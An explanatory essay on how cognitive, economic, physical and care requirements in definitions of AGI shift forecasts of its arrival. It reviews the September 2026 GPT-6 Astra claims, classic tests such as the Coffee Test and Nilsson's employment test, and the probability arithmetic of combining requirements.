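# How Physical and Care Requirements in Definitions of AGI Change Timeline Estimates

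## AGI, timeline estimates and why the definition decides the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about which tasks belong in that range. Some definitions cover only mental work, others cover paid work, and a few also include, explicitly or implicitly, using a body or caring for other people. Forecasters who give dates for AGI are therefore often predicting different things. A machine that can write software may exist many years before one that can also bathe a frail patient safely.

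### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the word no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more a matter of mission and spirit.

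Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had said much the same in March, before Astra existed. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) contrasted that earlier claim with the view in recent research papers that nobody had yet achieved AGI. TechSpot thought Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell chips on both occasions.

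Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, which reports the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agreed that the post looked more like marketing than measurement but concluded that AGI was here, at a low level of skill. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but conceded that it was "sort of" here.

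Other people put the date earlier still. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots already qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that this reasoning treats generality as separate from level of ability, so an early language model could be general without being very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need, and by that standard AGI has not arrived. They were all judging much the same machines, but their dates range from 2023 to some unknown future year because they applied different criteria.

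Most of this dispute concerned desk work, where the evidence is also mixed. Later in the autumn, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So a person can doubt that AGI has arrived even if their definition doesn't require physical work.

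### Older tests, and which of them need a body

The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, tried to settle the September claims by returning to tests proposed before Astra existed. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), begins by noting that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It adds that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

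The best evidence for calling Astra AGI was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and rules by trial and error. In April, Semafor had reported that the top models scored below 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the test makers' standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with a connection that preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. It also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the number of moves measures how much experience the player needed to learn the game. ARC Prize still did not call Astra AGI, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise called the result impressive but no proof. OpenAI's own figures, which like the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from tests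 that take place on a screen, included 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one of office automation.

The older proposals are more varied. The table lists the seven that the AGI Society names first, with what each requires of the machine.

| Test | What the machine must do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Pass for a person in written conversation | No |
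| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | No |
| Psychometric testing | Pass the tests psychologists give to people | Mostly not |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve problems with whatever objects are in a room | Not if the room is simulated |
| Coffee Test (Wozniak) | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee | Yes |
| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | For attending in person, but hardly for an online course |
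| Employment Test (Nilsson) | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Yes, for every job with manual work in it |

Nobody had run the Imitation Game or the Lovelace Test on Astra, so the AGI Society pointed to evidence from earlier GPT models. It also listed benchmarks for self-driving cars and for robots that handle objects, which a program without a body cannot attempt in the real world.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society also cautioned that Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. By the same reasoning, a good robot from one firm and a good language model from another do not make a single system that passes the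 Coffee Test until somebody connects them and shows that the combination works.

Most proposed tests of machine intelligence have not required a body. Efimov, in *Post-turing Methodology* (2020), classified the proposals as verbal or non-verbal and as virtual or physical, and found that most of those devised before 2008 were verbal and virtual, with a person typing and a machine answering. He judged non-verbal, physical tests the hardest for AI, because chance plays a large part in them and the surroundings are not standardised. He also describes a proposal that covers all four combinations. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that a machine should recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, understand language like a four-year-old, use its hands like a six-year-old and deal with other people like an eight-year-old. A model that excels at mathematics could still fail Brooks's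 test on manual dexterity.

### What a timeline estimate is

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when a defined AI capability will exist. A full estimate gives, for each year t, the probability P(T ≤ t) that the capability will have arrived by the end of that year, where T is the year of arrival. These probabilities never fall from one year to the next, because any arrival by 2030 is also an arrival by 2035.

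A forecaster's median date is the first year in which her probability that the capability has arrived reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives some capability a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 30% by 2029, 50% by 2032 and 75% by 2045. Her median date is 2032. She thinks the capability is about as likely to arrive by the end of that year as to arrive later or never, but she isn't predicting that it will arrive in 2032 itself. She also leaves a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2045 or never. Another forecaster could have the same median and be much more certain about the timing. A forecaster who thinks the capability will probably never arrive has no median date.

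Public predictions seldom come in this form. Altman and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank both predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot, but a year alone doesn't show how confident the speaker is. Brockman came a little closer in an interview just before the launch, which 卜 summarised in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个"在10万块GPU上训练的模型"*. He said that the point at which most people would recognise AGI might be the previous model, Astra or the next one. He gave a range, but left the threshold to the judgement of "most people".

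Even a careful forecast with a careful definition of AGI must specify what "arrive" means. It can mean that someone has built a system that does the task, perhaps only once, perhaps at great expense. It can also mean that the system is on sale, or that it is in wide use, which depends on price, trust, regulation and habit as well as on the technology. Astra moved quickly from the laboratory to the market. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, some organisations had it on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Fortune nevertheless warned its readers not to expect the model's computer skills in every office overnight. Robots take longer to move between these stages, because a company can copy software at almost no cost but has to manufacture, deliver and repair each machine.

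Cost can also separate the stages. When OpenAI's o3 model did unexpectedly well on an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, a single task cost about $30 in the cheaper setting and about $3,000 in the more expensive one, as Science News reported in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. The result showed that a machine could solve the puzzles, but at a price far too high for everyday use. Reliability has a similar effect. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours alone if a 50% success rate is enough, but only 70-minute tasks if the required rate is 80%. Forecasts of when AI will do a day's work unaided will therefore differ between those two standards, and even 80% would be far too low for a machine that lifts patients or minds a toddler.

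### How the term lost its physical part

The name is younger than the ambition. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on automated weapons production and the dangers of new technology, and hardly anyone noticed. In 2001, as Huxiu tells it, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. They rejected "real AI" and took up a suggestion from Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind. They learned of Gubrud's article only around 2005. (Science News dates the term to the middle of the twentieth century, which is right for the idea of a machine with human abilities but about forty years too early for the phrase.)

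The researchers who took up the term AGI were reacting against narrow successes such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They wanted to return to the older goal of a machine that could do what people do, which had included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease a car and get into a fight. Science News describes what came next as a series of retreats. AGI at first meant an autonomous computer able to do any human task, including fixing a car or making coffee. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the meaning to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

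Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives the same account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She says common definitions dropped their link to the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If she is right, people dropped the physical requirement because it was hard to meet, without having to show that it was irrelevant to intelligence. But Alan Turing had already left the body out in 1950, before disappointment with robots could have been a reason. Efimov recounts that Turing considered a machine with cameras, microphones and limbs, but chose to concentrate on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, which a machine could do with symbols alone. The cognitive-only definition, which counts mental tasks and leaves out bodily ones, therefore has a respectable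 precedent in Turing's work, as well as being convenient.

The difficulty that Mitchell describes is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who set it out in 1988. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers did long calculations decades before any robot could reliably fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec argued that natural selection refined seeing, balancing and grasping over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort or awareness and badly underestimate how much computation they take. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it, so machines can surpass them at it more easily.

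The paradox implies that judging machines by human standards can mislead forecasters. A person who can prove theorems can nearly always make coffee too, but a machine that can prove theorems may not be close to making coffee. The paradox doesn't provide an estimate of how far off that ability is, and since it describes only machines so far, the gap may not last.

### Four kinds of requirement

Definitions of AGI combine four kinds of requirement:

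- Cognitive: the system must match people at mental tasks, as in the paper *A Definition of AGI*, whose yardstick is a well-educated adult's ability in ten areas such as reasoning and memory.
- Economic: the system must do the work people are paid for, or produce a given market value.
- Physical: the system must act competently in the physical world, usually through a robot.
- Care: the system must be able to look after people, emotionally, bodily or both.

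The kinds overlap. A definition that covers every paid job includes plumbers and nursing assistants without mentioning robots, whereas one restricted to paid work at a computer excludes them. Care is the hardest to place. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in Information Age that OpenAI's economic definition favours productivity over other things of value, including care, and much care is unpaid. Care is also only partly physical, since a program can comfort a grieving person in conversation but cannot change a baby's nappy without hands.

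## What cognitive, economic, embodied and care-based definitions require

### Definitions that count only mental work

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI by cognitive ability alone. It requires an AI to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The ten domains they took from it are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the score, and a system counts as AGI only at 100%.

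GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are more useful for understanding the scale than for judging AI today. They also show why the definition requires 100%, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything it learned last week.

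Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the motors and other parts that make a machine move). They also describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. If physical skill were added as an eleventh, equally weighted domain, a program without a body could get full marks in the other ten and still score only about 91%.

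This scheme includes social ability only as small parts of broader abilities. Reasoning includes theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe or want, and vision includes recognising facial expressions. A system could do both perfectly without ever helping anyone.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. It ranks systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. An Emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The thresholds for Expert and Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Systems are compared only with people who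 have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in it.

"Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level as of September 2023. It described the Competent level as closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

All of these general levels cover non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not require it. They do require metacognition, such as the ability to learn a new task or to know when to ask for help. They leave out physical ability because most definitions already do so and because robots lag behind software. This fits Melanie Mitchell's account of how the field dropped physical tasks.

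DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 and this time included some bodily abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

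Generation means producing outputs, which include writing, operating a computer and motor control, the ability to control a body or a robot. Burnell and colleagues mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature only briefly, because they consider the importance of these senses for intelligence unclear. The effect of including motor control is hard to judge, since they have not settled how to combine the tasks within a faculty into one score. A chatbot that cannot move anything might beat the median person at generation through its writing alone if evaluators take an average, but it would fail if they required a pass on every ability.

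Their account of social cognition is fuller than the one in *A Definition of AGI*. It includes reading tone of voice and body language, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, but not comforting people or looking after them.

### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to approve each step. "Systems" is plural, so a language model from one laboratory and a robot from another might qualify together. "Outperform" is stricter than "match", but the charter does not specify which humans the systems must beat. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not specify whether to count jobs, tasks, hours or wages. "Economically valuable work" does not exempt manual labour.

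Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI never meant to include manual labour in its definition of AGI, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can drop a line of research for many reasons unrelated to a definition it published three years earlier. OpenAI has not clarified this since. In April 2026 its chief executive restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), but did not define AGI.

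Other objections concern how the definition measures AGI. Morris and colleagues point out that emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no clear economic value, although both can contribute to things that do, such as running a company or writing a bestseller. They add that a machine creates economic value only once people use it, so law or public opinion could keep a fully capable system below the threshold. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call the charter's definition impossible to assess because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks.

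Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had a similar idea before OpenAI existed. He wanted to replace Turing's imitation game with an employment test. In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explainer *What is AGI?* (2013), he later relaxed the test so that machines only had to be able to automate a job, whether or not anybody used them to do so. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

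Unlike OpenAI, Nilsson gave examples. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), list 22 jobs from an American register of more than 1,500. They include programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but at least nine are plainly manual, such as dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer. The list also includes home health aide and marriage and family counsellor, so Nilsson required both physical and emotional care, although he never named care as a condition.

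Some definitions use paid work as the standard but explicitly exclude manual work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that measures what AI systems can do, defines the term as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an Economic Turing Test, described in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). An AI passes the test for a given job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, so one well-paid lawyer counts for as much as several cleaners.

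### Could remote work alone be enough?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the word "most". In 2020, University of Chicago economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many American jobs people could do entirely from home. They used government surveys of what each occupation involves, and ruled out those that depend on things such as working outdoors or operating vehicles. They concluded that 37% of jobs could be done at home, accounting for 46% of all wages.

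An AI without a body that outperformed people in every one of those jobs, and did nothing else, would fall well short of half of all jobs. By wages it would miss half by four percentage points, so it would also narrowly fail Mann's test. But the charter refers to work, not jobs, and many of the other jobs include some desk work. A surgeon writes up notes, and a shop manager orders stock. The other jobs account for 54% of wages, and the AI would need to do only about one-thirteenth of that work, measured by wages, to pass the halfway mark. That seems easily within reach, so on this reading an AI without a body could satisfy OpenAI's definition.

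The 46% is approximate. Dingel and Neiman counted most jobs in education as possible from home, which is generous for jobs teaching young children. Their figure is also for the United States, while the charter refers to humans in general, and they found that a smaller share of jobs can be done from home in poorer countries. Prices will also change. If AI makes desk work very cheap, people will spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on manual work. A system that meets the definition at 2020 wages might therefore no longer meet it after its own arrival changes wages.

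Wages also leave out unpaid work, which includes a great deal of care. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work every day, equivalent to two billion people working full time. This includes cooking and cleaning for a household as well as feeding a baby or nursing a parent. At the minimum wage, it would be worth about 9% of the world's output. Nilsson excluded all of this work by referring to tasks at which people are employed. Whether the charter excludes it is less clear, because unpaid work can be economically valuable.

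A measure based on wages gives a machine no credit for unpaid care, even if it takes over every parent's night feeds. Including unpaid care would make the definition harder to meet through remote work. If unpaid care were worth a fifth as much as all wages, and none of it could be done remotely, the 46% would fall to about 38%.

### Definitions that need a body

The best-known physical test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot able to make coffee in a house it had never seen before. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues proposed this task as a possible definition of AGI. As MIRI quotes the definition, the robot must go into an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. MIRI's writer guessed that this was harder than a 30-minute Turing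 test but easier than earning a university degree in person or passing the employment test.

Gary Marcus has proposed a broader version, in which the machine works as a competent cook in any kitchen. The other four of his five tasks, such as understanding a novel or writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, do not require a body.

Passing the coffee test is only weak evidence that a robot is general, though failing it counts against a claim of physical generality. MIRI points out that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google got its cars to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. A robot trained on thousands of kitchens and nothing else could likewise pass the coffee test without being general.

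Later authors have tried to define physical generality itself. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define embodied AGI as AI with a body that interacts as people do and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world at a human level of skill. They set out five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

- L1: the robot reliably does a single task, such as grasping objects.
- L2: it breaks an instruction down into simple actions it already knows, such as grasping and then cutting.
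- L3: it handles many kinds of task and reacts as things change, but is unreliable with entirely new ones.
- L4: it copes with a broad range of tasks it has never met.
- L5: it can meet a wide range of people's daily needs, and understands their emotions and relationships.

In May 2025 they put the best robots between L1 and L2. Forecasts of embodied AGI need to specify a level, since L4 already counts as general-purpose in this scheme and L5 is much more demanding. L5 would also be hard to verify because it requires self-awareness and human-like ways of updating memories, which concern how a machine works inside rather than what it can do. Morris and colleagues reject requirements of that type for this reason.

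In October 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) proposed a more measurable definition of physical AGI as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. Such a system must solve unfamiliar real problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. The paper assesses it on four dimensions: breadth (the range of conditions in which it works), depth (how well it works in them), plasticity (how efficiently it learns something new) and continuity (whether the learning lasts).

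They argue that counting tasks measures breadth poorly, because many tasks with different names use the same grasp, while a small change in friction can demand quite different control. They also count any human demonstration or adjustment as part of the resources used for learning. So a robot that folds laundry perfectly in a thousand homes, but needs its engineers back before it can make a bed, does not qualify. They require this competence only relative to a stated scope and budget, and set no numerical pass mark.

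### Does intelligence need a body?

Wang and Sun describe two common views, that a body is necessary for achieving AGI and that having one is part of what AGI means. Evidence bears differently on these two views, which people often conflate.

The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) makes a strong form of the claim that a body is necessary for reaching AGI. It argues that a body gives a system its own goals, an accurate sense of its own state and endless chances to explore, and that flexible intelligence grows out of these. The claim about goals is too strong, because a factory arm that repeats the same weld all day has a body, but nobody would say it has goals of its own.

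The Shanghai team give a more concrete example of a robot pulling on a drawer that doesn't open. The drawer may be latched or jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip, and all three can look the same. To find out which it is, the robot has to pull carefully and feel what happens. Some knowledge comes only from acting on things, so a system that has only read about drawers may lack it.

Morris and colleagues allow that some kinds of knowledge may require a body. If they do, a program without one will fail the cognitive tests that depend on such knowledge, so the definition needs no separate physical clause. A program that passes those tests without a body did not need one. Results so far favour the view that a body is unnecessary, at least for work on a screen. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded at unfamiliar puzzles without needing to have handled any objects. These results are much weaker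 evidence about physical tasks, because hardly any of the tests used to support claims of AGI involve touching anything.

Whether AGI must include physical skill is a matter of definition, so no experiment will settle it. One argument for including it is that moving about and using one's hands are among the most impressive things people do. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, use this argument to criticise a definition by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They do not see how a system can be called general if it can do any "cognitive task" but need not be able to walk. However, they do not want to add a body to the definition. They think human abilities are themselves specialised for survival, and would replace AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system learns important tasks.

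*A Definition of AGI* makes the main opposing argument, that a robot's performance depends on its motors and sensors as well as its software. A robot with weak fingers will spill the coffee however good its software is. One way to check is to have a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can make coffee with it, the hardware is good enough and the software is at fault. The Shanghai team likewise recommend recording what a robot sensed, what it tried to do and what happened. An engineer can then distinguish a failure to carry out a sound choice, which is clearly a hardware failure, from a lack of information or a bad choice, which may not be.

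Disability provides another argument against requiring physical skill. A person who cannot move their arms or legs is no less intelligent for that, so it seems wrong to demand working limbs of an intelligent machine. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. This is a good reason not to make manual skill a condition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a mind can develop without a body. Hawking grew up with the full use of his, and people paralysed from birth still have bodies and usually see, hear and feel. The argument also raises a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because a system that cannot process sound loses marks in their scheme for working memory as well as for hearing, even though deaf people are no less intelligent.

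The argument from disability doesn't apply to economic definitions. Nilsson included the roofer's helper because carrying tiles is work that someone has to do, regardless of what it implies about intelligence. A researcher can reasonably exclude physical ability from a measure of intelligence, but not from an estimate of when machines could do most human work.

### Who makes care a condition

None of the widely cited definitions of AGI explicitly requires a system to look after people. Wang and Sun's fifth level comes closest because it covers daily needs and emotional understanding, but they do not mention nursing or raising children. Fletcher and Khan propose judging AGI partly by the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which includes bodily skill and skill with other people, but a system might have both and still be unable to look after anyone.

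More often, definitions include care through the jobs they cover. Nilsson's list includes it, as does any definition that covers every occupation, such as full automation of labour (FAOL) in expert surveys. A definition that covers only "most" economically valuable work does not require care, because an AI could outperform people at most of that work and still be useless in every nursery and nursing home.

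Several critics object to this neglect, or to the narrow idea of intelligence behind it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that caring for others takes a distinct kind of intelligence that philosophers, psychologists and economists have long overlooked. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova*, published in January 2025, describes human intelligence as bound up with the body and relationships, and mentions what people learn from an illness or an embrace of reconciliation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues more broadly that choosing goals for AI involves value judgements that talk of AGI tends to hide.

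But none of these critics offers a care-based definition of AGI. Gopnik doubts that general intelligence exists, the Vatican denies that a machine's abilities are comparable with human understanding, and Blili-Hamelin's group wants researchers to stop aiming at AGI. A forecaster who says that AGI must be able to care for people is therefore usually adding a condition to an existing definition, or reading one into a phrase such as "every job".

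| Definition | Mental tasks | Paid work | Physical skill | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten domains | No | No | No, though it includes theory of mind |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Most, at the median of skilled adults | No | No | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | No | Includes motor control, with no fixed weight | No, though it includes social skills |
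| METR | Expert level | The vast majority of non-physical work | No | Only work that needs no hands |
| OpenAI's charter | Whatever the work needs | Most of it, with no stated measure | Unclear | Not necessarily |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Whatever the jobs need | Half of jobs, weighted by money | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Nilsson's employment test | Whatever the jobs need | The jobs people ordinarily do | Yes | Yes, through caring jobs |
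| Coffee test | Enough to use a strange kitchen | No | Yes | No |
| Wang and Sun, L5 | Yes, including human-like cognition | No | Yes | Nearly: daily needs and emotional understanding |
| Shanghai team's physical AGI | Broad reasoning and learning | No | Yes | Not stated |

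## How an added requirement changes the probability of AGI by a given year

### The latest date decides

If a definition of AGI demands several abilities, AGI arrives when the last of them does. Let T₁ be the year in which AI matches people at mental tasks, T₂ the year for physical tasks and T₃ the year for looking after people. The year of AGI is then

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃)

where max picks out the largest number, here the latest year. If the three years are 2030, 2037 and 2041, AGI arrives in 2041. A definition without care would put it in 2037, and a cognitive-only definition in 2030. Each new requirement adds a number to the brackets, which can make the maximum later or leave it where it was, but cannot make it earlier. If a single system must have all the abilities, the year in which somebody manages to combine them goes into the brackets too.

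The chance that all three abilities exist by 2035 can't be higher than the chance that the first two do, because any future with all three by then also has the first two.

People often break this rule, including professional forecasters. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Their average was 0.47%, although the second event is a special case of the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. A vivid story about robot nurses may make a forecast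 of AGI more believable in the same way, even though the extra detail should lower its probability.

Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. This fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 11% when they also gave their answers as numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages. A forecaster can do something similar by estimating each ability separately and imagining 100 possible futures.

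### How far the abilities arrive together

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives cognitive ability an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, physical ability 50% and care 30%. In 100 equally likely futures, cognitive ability arrives in time in 80, physical ability in 50 and care in 30. The number of futures with all three also depends on how much these groups overlap.

If the abilities are independent, meaning that the arrival of one is no evidence about the others, the forecaster can multiply their probabilities to get 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%. If they overlap as much as possible, all 30 futures with care are among the 50 with physical ability, which are all among the 80 with cognitive ability. The chance of all three is then 30%, the maximum, because only 30 futures have care. If they overlap as little as possible, the chance could be zero, because 20 futures lack cognitive ability, 50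 lack physical ability and 70 lack care. Those add up to 140, so each of the 100 futures could lack at least one ability.

With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three chances, the formulas are:

- Independent abilities: p₁ × p₂ × p₃
- Highest possible chance: min(p₁, p₂, p₃), the smallest of the three
- Lowest possible chance: max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2)

For a definition with only the cognitive and physical requirements, the chance is 40% if they are independent and lies between 30% and 50% in any case. (With two requirements, the lowest possible chance is p₁ + p₂ − 1.)

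Real abilities are unlikely to be independent. Faster chips and better learning methods help with all three, and a war or a collapse in investment would delay all three. These shared influences raise the probability of having all three above 12%. Competition for the same engineers and money lowers it, though probably by less.

The meaning of care matters here as well. A robot that can wash and lift a patient must already have a good deal of physical skill. Suppose it has everything the physical requirement demands. Then the 30 futures with care all lie among the 50 with physical ability, so care arrives in 60% of those. The general formula is

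P(all three) = p₁ × P(physical, given cognitive) × P(care, given both)

If cognitive ability is independent of the other two, the probability of meeting all three requirements is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%, twice the earlier figure. If care means only emotional competence in conversation, it needs no robot and probably depends much more on cognitive ability.

Forecasters can easily misuse this formula by using unconditional estimates for 2035 as the second and third terms. The forecaster's 50% estimate for physical ability includes futures in which AI research has stalled. Once she assumes that cognitive AI has arrived, she should exclude most of those futures, and her estimate for physical ability should probably rise. The error grows with the number of requirements. Ten requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, have a joint chance of 35% if they are independent and 90% if they are all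 met in the same futures.

When a definition of AGI has several requirements, the median date for AGI can't be earlier than the latest of the medians for the separate requirements, and it may be later. Suppose cognitive and physical ability each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If they always arrive together, the median date for having both is also 2035. If they are independent, the chance of having both by 2035 is only 25%, so the median is later.

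### When physical ability follows cognitive ability

Forecasters often estimate the physical date by starting from the cognitive one and adding a robot lag of L years:

T₂ = T₁ + L

If a definition of AGI has both cognitive and physical requirements, AGI arrives in year T = T₁ + max(0, L), where T₁ is the year AI meets the cognitive requirement and L is the number of years from then until robots meet the physical one. For example, if AI meets the cognitive requirement in 2030 and the lag is seven years, AGI arrives in 2037. If robots are ready first, L is negative and the physical requirement doesn't delay AGI.

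A requirement also adds no delay if another requirement in the definition takes longer to meet. Suppose again that care arrives in 2041. Adding a physical requirement to a definition that already includes care will not change its date unless the robot lag is more than 11 years. The number of years a requirement adds therefore depends on what is already in the definition. Adding physical ability to the cognitive-only definition delays the date by seven years, and then adding care delays it by four more. In the opposite order, care adds 11 years and physical ability adds none.

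With an uncertain lag, a forecaster has to add up the combinations:

P(T₂ ≤ t) = sum over all years s of P(T₁ = s) × P(L ≤ t − s, given T₁ = s)

Suppose cognitive ability will arrive in either 2030 or 2036, with equal chances, and the lag before physical ability will be either two or eight years, also with equal chances. If the two are independent, physical ability arrives in 2032 with probability 25%, 2038 with probability 50% and 2044 with probability 25%, so the median is 2038. A forecaster who added the lower median lag (two years) to the lower median cognitive date (2030) would get 2032, which is six years too early.

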